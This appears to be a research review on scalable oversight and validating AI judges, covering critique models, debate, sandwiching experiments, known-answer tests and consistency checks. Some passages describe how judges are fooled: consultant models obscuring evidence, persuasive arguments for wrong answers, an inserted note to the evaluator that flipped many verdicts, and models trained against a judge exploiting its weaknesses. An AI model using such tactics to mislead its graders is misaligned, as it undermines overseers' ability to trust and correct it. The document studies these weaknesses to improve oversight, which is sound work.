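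To test whether raters had found more faults simply because they accepted false criticisms, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw and record what it was. Other raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The summary writers considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the unassisted raters. Critiques therefore helped raters find more flaws without making them noticeably less accurate, though assisted raters still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

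Saunders and colleagues also found that models were better at telling whether an answer was flawed than at pointing out the flaw in a critique, with no clear sign that the gap was smaller for larger models. A rater who relies on critiques may therefore approve an output that the model would have classed as flawed.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise ChatGPT's answers. Most of its training data came from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described the bugs, and then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors had inserted the bugs themselves, they knew what a good critique should find.

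CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For ChatGPT's own bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections far more often than people did. Reviewers who edited its critiques were more thorough than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT.

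The researchers also ran CriticGPT on training data that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques affected raters, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. It does show that CriticGPT can help reviewers find answers worth rechecking.

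The harm from a critic's invented faults depends on how many of them the rater dismisses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, and an unaided rater catches 50 of them and passes everything else, making 50 errors. A critic finds the real fault in 80 of the bad answers and invents a fault in 180 of the good ones. A rater who believes every critique passes 20 bad answers and rejects 180 good ones, making 200 errors. A rater who accepts all the real faults must dismiss more than 150 of the 180 invented ones to make fewer errors than without the critic.

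McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques, which made more claims, caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. They could adjust this balance with a search procedure, but did not know which balance would help raters most.

### Debate

If a rater cannot tell whether a critique is right, a second model can criticise the critique. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker grader picks the winner. Each model is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent. The paper's only experiment was a basic one with images of handwritten digits.

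*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories available to the debaters but not to the grader.

1. The grader sees a question with two possible answers, one of them correct.
2. Each debater receives one answer to defend and writes an argument of up to 150 words. Both write at the same time.
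3. A program marks each quotation as verified if it appears word for word in the story.
4. The debaters read each other's arguments and write new ones, for three rounds in total.
5. The grader reads the transcript and picks an answer.

The main comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the grader asks questions. The researchers had the consultant defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

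| Grader | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. With an opponent, persuasive models were relatively better at defending the correct answer, which supports the central assumption of debate.

Consultancy is easy to beat, however. A grader who always believes the consultant will be right only 50% of the time, because the consultant is wrong half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an experiment by Michael and colleagues in which many rater errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can prevent this by quoting the missing passage. When the grader lacks only the text, debate may help mainly by supplying quotations.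 A grader who has the full text of a proof but cannot follow it has a different problem.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks on which the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. The study used nine tasks of 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped when the judge could not see a source text, but it gave weaker judges little or no advantage on the other tasks.

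They also let a model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary grading. When the model argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When it debated an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Weak judges and stronger debaters in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which neither side has to defend an answer it considers wrong. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. The same model also acts as a critic, which can agree or disagree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

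The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with automatic checks that supplied the correct verdicts. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and recall *R* is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that the judge identifies. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.41.

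| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

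Of the five changes, only the three large gains were statistically significant. A simpler prompt for the judge halved the gain for the first pair to 7.3 points, but it remained significant. In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

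Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the pairs that benefited, the judges checked the work themselves in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reached after a debate. With gpt-oss, this share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, apparently because the critic's presence made the judge less inclined to check.

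Neither condition held in the two pairs that showed no gain, so the experiment cannot show whether either alone would be enough. The explanation is also tentative because it rests on only five pairs. Developers can still measure both conditions before they use a critic, but comparing the critic with the judge requires items whose correct verdicts they already know.

Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the pairs that benefited, removing all later arguments left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. For grading programs and puzzles, a single independent critique may therefore be as useful as a full debate while using less compute. The study did not test whether this holds for essays or research reports, where an objection may be much harder to check.

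Human raters who are swayed by confidence or fluency may also be swayed by the more fluent debater, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes such biases its central objection to debate.

### Testing the help with experts who stay out of it

Higher agreement between aided raters and a judge is poor evidence that the help works, because both may have read the same misleading critique. In 2021, Cotra proposed a better test called "sandwiching", in which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another.

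1. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts.
2. The participants use the model and the method under test to do the task as well as they can. They may not consult experts or anything that experts have written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the results are good.
4. Only then do experts mark the results. If the participants were wrong, the researchers improve the method and try again.

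The participants have a capable but unreliable assistant and nobody to ask, just like raters whose model is more capable than any human. The researchers then use the experts to check whether the participants' confidence was justified. To test a grading method this way, researchers have raters judge outputs with the method's help and measure how often their verdicts match the experts'.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of this kind. It used a simple form of help, in that participants could chat with a language model before answering. They had up to five minutes for each question, and the questions were either from the MMLU exam set or about stories of around 5,000 words. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without it.

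| | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model closed about 55% of the gap between individual participants and experts on MMLU and 63% on the reading task. Participants learned not to accept its answers without checking them. Some restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether its answers conflicted, and others asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

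The participants were still overconfident. When the weighted vote's confidence was 99%, the highest possible, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of reading questions. Bowman and colleagues note that participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they had little means of checking them. To certify outputs with such a method, a rater would need to know when it fails, and these participants often did not.

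The experiment was easier than the full design. It used multiple-choice questions with existing answer keys instead of experts. The participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they could see which strategies worked, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half to the second. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing too well alone. This kept the participants weaker than the model, but it may also have removed people the model would not have helped.

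### When no expert exceeds the model

Sandwiching requires experts who can tell whether the participants were right, and no such experts exist when a model exceeds everyone. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that methods for helping people evaluate AI outputs are difficult to verify because they are meant for tasks that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate. A method that lets nurses grade medical advice as well as specialists do might fail when specialists use it to grade advice that no doctor understands.

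Bowman and colleagues answer that experts are needed only while researchers develop a method. Once it works on the first attempt across many different tasks and with increasingly capable models, people could trust it without experts. This is a reasonable way to gain confidence, but it requires extrapolating to stronger models, which may make new kinds of mistakes or argue for them in ways that no participant has encountered.

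Researchers can partly test whether today's findings extrapolate to much stronger models by varying the gap between grader and model. The evidence so far is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that graders became more accurate as the debaters grew more persuasive, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. But Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues in which success rates fell in all four oversight games, including debate, as the supervised system grew stronger. If a method gets steadily worse as the gap grows, its success in today's small-gap experiments is weak evidence that it will work for a model far more capable than its raters.

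When no expert is available to check aided raters' verdicts, researchers can sometimes use later results instead. They can ask the raters to judge a claim from a project that was completed after the model's training data ended, then compare the verdicts with the project's results. Recording how an experiment turned out doesn't require someone more capable than the model. This method only works for questions whose answers eventually become known.

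Mathematical proofs about debate can also support the extrapolation without experts. The original theory assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps, which is impractical. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can always succeed in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. These guarantees hold only if the person at the end judges the small remaining question correctly.

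### Parts that remain a matter of judgement

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object that some of those small questions are not easy. They discuss plans to have AI agents do most of the research on whether future AI systems are safe. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

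Many methods for helping graders work by breaking a hard question into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of these parts will also be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about a different, more capable model. Similarly, raters assessing a treatment plan can check each cited trial and drug interaction, but someone still has to decide how far a trial in 50-year-olds applies to an 85-year-old patient. Two debaters can present the considerations on both sides without making that decision any easier.

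Raters can judge every part correctly and still make mistakes when combining the parts. Suppose ten studies each support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for helping graders do not handle such dependencies well, because they mostly assume that combining the parts is straightforward.

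They accept that breaking up a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say it is an open question how often this is true in safety research. One test they propose is a version of sandwiching, in which non-experts use different kinds of help on fuzzy tasks that experts can supervise. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few informative new studies, so that human reviewers have less to read and fewer dependencies to consider.

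The objection is most serious when people don't discover mistakes in time to correct them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most fields, later experiments and experience expose errors that reviewers missed. A company that follows a bad management plan may notice within a year and change course, but someone who wrongly certifies a dangerous AI system as safe may not get another chance.

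## Testing a judge on answers that are already known

For some outputs, the correct verdict is known without anyone having to judge them. A program may have checked the answer, someone may have planted an error in it, or later events may have settled the question. A known-answer test measures a judge's accuracy on such items directly, without assumptions about how raters err. But people want to use the judge on essays, research reports and medical advice, where these methods cannot establish the correct verdict.

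### Outputs that a program can check

Code, numerical answers and formal proofs can all be checked mechanically. Unit tests run a program on inputs whose correct results are known. A numerical answer can be compared with an answer key. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean. To test a judge, researchers show it the output without the result of the check and count how often its verdict matches that result.

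Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested judges on 180 prompts that each have a single correct answer. Each judge scored 16 responses per prompt and succeeded if the response it ranked highest was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning succeeded on 94.6% of the prompts and GPT-5.6 on 91.2%, but GPT-5.6 without reasoning succeeded on 74.4%.

Each kind of check gives a certain verdict in one direction only.

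| Check | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A program that fails a valid test is wrong | A program that passes may fail on other inputs |
| Final answer | A solution with the wrong answer is wrong | A solution with the right answer may rest on invalid reasoning |
| Lean | A proof that passes establishes the formal statement | A proof that fails may only have a fault in its formal version |

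Judges usually read proofs in ordinary prose, and a prose proof may still be sound even if the proof checker Lean rejects its formal version. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the judge on proofs of statements that Lean has verified to be false, since every such proof must contain an error. If a model writes 200 prose proofs of such statements and the judge passes 30, it accepts 15% of these flawed proofs. Researchers can measure this rate without asking a mathematician to read any of the proofs.

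### Pairs in which one answer is wrong

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, turned mechanical checks into a test for judges that compare two answers. They built it as follows:

1. They took difficult questions from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, all with a way to check answers automatically.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the automatic check marked every answer.
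3. GPT-4o-mini checked the answers again. The researchers dropped those on which the two checks differed, because the first one sometimes rejected a correct answer over its formatting.
4. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a right answer with a wrong one.

This produced 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge can't rely much on differences in style. Tan and colleagues also reasoned that when GPT-4o answers a question correctly only some of the time, its wrong answers will be hard to tell from its right ones.

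Each judge saw every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. It scored a point if it chose the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than guessing, but that comparison only fits a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps the same answer when the order is reversed.

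The table gives results with a more elaborate prompt for the older models, and Subramanian's results from 2026 for the newer ones.

| Judge | Score on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% |

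Subramanian's scoring was more lenient because it averaged over the two orders instead of requiring a consistent choice, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been right in one order on every pair it failed, its average accuracy would have been only 82%.

A score of 94.7% means that the best judge now recognises nearly all the mistakes GPT-4o made on these questions in 2024. It is weaker evidence about how well the judge would recognise mistakes by current models. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o. Sonnet's own score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, as expected, because the method selects questions that are difficult for the answering model. But GPT-4o's score also fell, from 56.6% to 53.9%, even though it was no longer judging its own mistakes, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell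 from 52.3% to 45.2%.

A public test can also become less reliable as it ages. Tan and colleagues suspected that judges scored up to 97% on RewardBench's reasoning questions because developers had trained on the same data. JudgeBench's pairs have been public long enough that developers could have trained on them too.

### Planted errors

When most outputs are good, a random sample contains too few bad ones to test a judge properly. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked a judge's verdicts on whether 105 responses from new frontier models were faithful. The judge called all of them faithful, which matched the researchers' labels on 102 and missed the three inaccurate ones. Three inaccurate responses are too few to show how well the judge detects them, since a judge that catches half of all inaccuracies would miss all three one time in eight.

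Researchers can get more bad outputs by planting errors in good ones, as McAleese and colleagues did with bugs in code. Planting an error takes less skill than finding it. Someone who would miss a wrong sign on page 12 of a proof can still put one there, as long as the original proof is correct and the sign matters. So these tests can be harder than anything their makers could grade unaided.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of deliberately bad responses in daily use. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, runs 21 judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, a mishandled crisis or an answer that does the pupil's work. The judges raised so many false alarms that analysts could not keep up. In one case, an upgrade to the underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although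 the responses had not got worse.

The company made the judges more lenient by choosing a suitable model for each one, rewriting the rubrics to fail only clear and serious violations, and, in most cases, requiring several runs of the same judge to agree before raising an alarm. More lenient judges could miss real failures, so the team wrote 570 responses with an unmistakable failure, between 12 and 79 per judge, had people review the responses, and checked that the judges still failed them.

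| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on 2,482 ordinary and difficult test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Alarms that were justified | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| Planted failures caught, by judge | 73% to 100% | 100% for every judge |

A judge that catches every planted failure in a small set may still miss many others. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate starts at 73.5% for a judge that caught all 12 of its planted failures, and at 95.4% for the judge that caught all 79. The team used these same cases to choose the final settings, so some settings may have passed by luck.

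The larger gap is that the set contains no borderline cases. The researchers removed them all, and the new rubrics deliberately let minor and debatable failures pass, so the set cannot show how many moderate failures the judges now miss. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that they did not validate the judges against human labels. The set is well designed for its actual purpose, which is to detect a judge that has stopped working. A team that reruns it after each change can tell a broken judge from a real change in the responses.

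A set with only bad responses has to be paired with good ones, because a judge that fails everything would also catch all 570.

The judge should also be tested with the same material it will have in use. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested judges on texts already labeled for errors. In one, an AI assistant had looked for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources did not give one. Three times, a judge shown only this reply found nothing wrong with it. When it was also given the sources, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

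On a larger dataset, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the sources and 0.78 to 0.80 with them. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty texts that a judge flags and the share of sound texts that it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. A judge that catches every planted spelling mistake or broken sentence may therefore be close to useless at catching claims that contradict a source it was not given.

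### Answers that arrive later

Researchers can ask a judge which of two forecasts of a future event is better, record its verdict, and check that verdict once the outcome is known. The outcome can't have leaked into the judge's training data, because the event hadn't happened when the judge chose.

A single outcome, however, is a poor guide to which forecast was better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. 70% of the time the event happens, and the 90% forecast looks better even though it is worse. The usual remedy is to average the Brier score over many questions. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Over 100 independent questions like this one, the better forecaster has the better average about 98% of the time. A test of a judge therefore needs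 many forecasts from each forecaster, and the judge should compare whole sets of them.

Waiting also limits which questions researchers can use. They can soon test a judge's verdicts on forecasts for next month, but developers will have replaced the judge long before anyone can test its verdicts on forecasts for 2040.

### Contradictions as evidence of error

Some errors are visible without an answer key because two verdicts cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for such contradictions in models that exceed their human evaluators. They write a check as

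*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

Here *f* is the model, *P* is a human-verifiable relation between inputs, and *Q* is a relation that the correct outputs must satisfy when *P* holds. For example, if *x*₁ is the question of whether Argentina will win the World Cup and *x*₂ is the question of whether it will get past the group stage, the second probability must be at least as high as the first. A model that breaks this rule has given at least one wrong answer, but the check does not show which.

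Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change who is winning. Yet across 200,000 such boards, doing so shifted Leela's evaluation, which ranges from −1 to 1, by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess could see that these evaluations contradict each other.

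They also tested two language models from 2023 on forecasting. The table shows how often each model broke a rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecast records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
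| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In a third test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether suspects should get bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

The same rules apply to judges. A judge must prefer the same answer when two answers swap places. It must give opposite replies to "Is this proof valid?" and "Does this proof contain an error?", and adding a mistake to a solution must not raise its mark. Such tests also give a minimum error rate. If swapping the order changes a judge's verdict on a share *d* of pairs, one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong, so at least *d*/2 of its verdicts across both orders are wrong. In Subramanian's study, a small judge, Kev-4B, changed its verdict on 38.6% of the JudgeBench pairs, so at least 19.3% of its verdicts were wrong. Its accuracy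 after combining both orders was 66.6%, which suggests the swap exposed only some of its errors.

Passing these tests proves much less. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict when the order changes, and never ranks three answers in a circle. A judge that fails every solution satisfies the rule about added mistakes. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

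Developers can also remove the contradictions they test for without making the model more reliable. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. A judge's developer should therefore keep some checks out of tuning. Fluri and colleagues also found up to nine times as many contradictions in the chess engine Leela when they searched deliberately for troublesome positions as when they used random ones.

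### From known answers to open-ended outputs

Researchers who rely on a known-answer test for a judge of essays or research reports are making an argument with two premises:

1. The judge is accurate on items with known answers.
2. Those items resemble the open-ended outputs in what makes them hard to judge.
3. Therefore the judge is accurate on the open-ended outputs too.

The first premise can be checked by measurement, and it is now often true for the best judges. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and a shared topic is not enough to establish it. A multiple-choice question about cardiology and a treatment plan for a heart patient can be hard for entirely different reasons.

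Outputs are harder to judge when a stronger model wrote them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges stay accurate as the models they grade improve. They sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. As in JudgeBench, each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The researchers trained judges using all nine combinations of three language models and three training methods.

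All nine judges that were trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on strong models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The strong models' answers do not seem to have been harder to judge, since eight of the nine judges trained on them did better on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers. The loss therefore came mostly from unfamiliarity, which retraining can fix if someone has correct labels for the new answers. Such labels exist for mathematics problems with an answer key, but nobody can supply them for research reports by a model that is more capable than every rater.

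A loss of up to six points is modest, but the models also changed only modestly, with the oldest dating from June 2024 and the newest from March 2025. The study covers small judges with special training. These judges also lost some accuracy on questions that were not in their training, even when the answers came from the same group of models.

The second premise is weaker still when the task changes. Subramanian tested 14 cheap judges that, like JEV, return probabilities without writing out any reasoning. When given one reference answer per question and asked only whether a response's final answer matched it, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench. A judge can therefore do very well on these pairs without finding the faulty step in an argument, as long as it has the right answer, either from a reference or from solving the problem itself. Proofs and policy recommendations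 have no final answer to compare.

Comparing a judge's marks with experts' marks on proofs directly tests whether its skill extends beyond matching answers, and the results are mixed. GPT-5's near-human accuracy in *The Open Proof Corpus* is good evidence that a strong judge's skill does extend to proofs. However, ProofGrader overrated some well-structured solutions with a false central claim. A judge that relies on structure could do well on items with a final answer and then fail on proofs. These comparisons widen the range of tested outputs, but only to those that experts are competent to mark, so they don't cover outputs that nobody can mark.

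A judge's accuracy on known answers also may not carry over to long inputs or to answers written to persuade it. The strongest of Subramanian's cheap judges matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning on short pairs but fell 10 to 12 points behind it on long inputs. Subramanian also inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer of each pair. The note reversed 4.7% of pplx-decider's correct verdicts and 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's, although the two judges had similar scores on JudgeBench (81.1% and 79.7%). Training a model against a judge rewards it for exploiting such weaknesses, which a test on ordinary answers would not reveal.

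Evidence also supports the second premise. Subramanian found that two general leaderboards without any judging tasks predicted how accurate the cheap judges would be, with correlations of 0.96 across 12 models and 0.95 across nine. Without one family of models, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.78. Judging evidently draws on general ability, so a judge that does well on one kind of item will tend to do well on others. But the correlations would be just as high if every judge's accuracy fell by 20 points on harder outputs.

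### Plotting accuracy against difficulty

Researchers can test the second premise further by sorting known-answer items from easy to hard and measuring how the judge's accuracy changes with difficulty. They need a measure of difficulty that also applies to the open-ended outputs, such as the time an expert takes to check an item or the capability of the model that wrote it. If accuracy stays level across a wide range of difficulty, it is reasonable to use the judge on slightly harder items. If accuracy falls steadily, researchers can use the trend to roughly forecast accuracy on harder items. If accuracy collapses at some level of difficulty, they should not use the judge beyond that level.

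Suppose a judge is right on 96% of items that take an expert 15 minutes to check, 94% of those that take an hour and 91% of those that take four hours. A logistic curve, the usual choice for success rates, fitted to these figures predicts 87% at 16 hours and 81% at 64 hours. But a judge that can follow any argument up to five hours long and guesses beyond that could produce the same three figures. Only harder items with known answers would distinguish the two cases, because both judges would score about the same on more items of the same difficulty.

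Plotting a judge's accuracy against the time needed to solve each problem could also make the judge look stronger or weaker than it is, because solving a problem and checking a solution are different skills. On JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the programming problems but judged only 64% of the pairs of answers correctly, while GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly.

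The best-known plot of this kind concerns models that perform tasks instead of judging them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, which evaluates AI capabilities, introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly outside that range. It therefore increased much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in task length. If judging follows a similar pattern, someone who tests a judge only on items from the flat stretch will see steady accuracy and wrongly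 expect it to continue.

Tasks with known answers may also be easier for models than other tasks of the same length. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's suggestion that AI agents did better on one set of programming tasks because the tasks had precise, checkable specifications, or because companies already train on similar ones. Either explanation would weaken the argument that a judge's accuracy on known answers carries over to open-ended outputs, because the property that makes an item usable in a known-answer test would also make the judge more accurate on it.

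*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one such task, METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

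This result bears directly on the second premise because scoring philosophical arguments is a judge's task. Models have improved rapidly at coding without reaching human-level judgment of philosophy. However, people presumably set the standard for scoring those arguments, so a model that judged philosophy better than they do would have lost marks wherever it disagreed with them.
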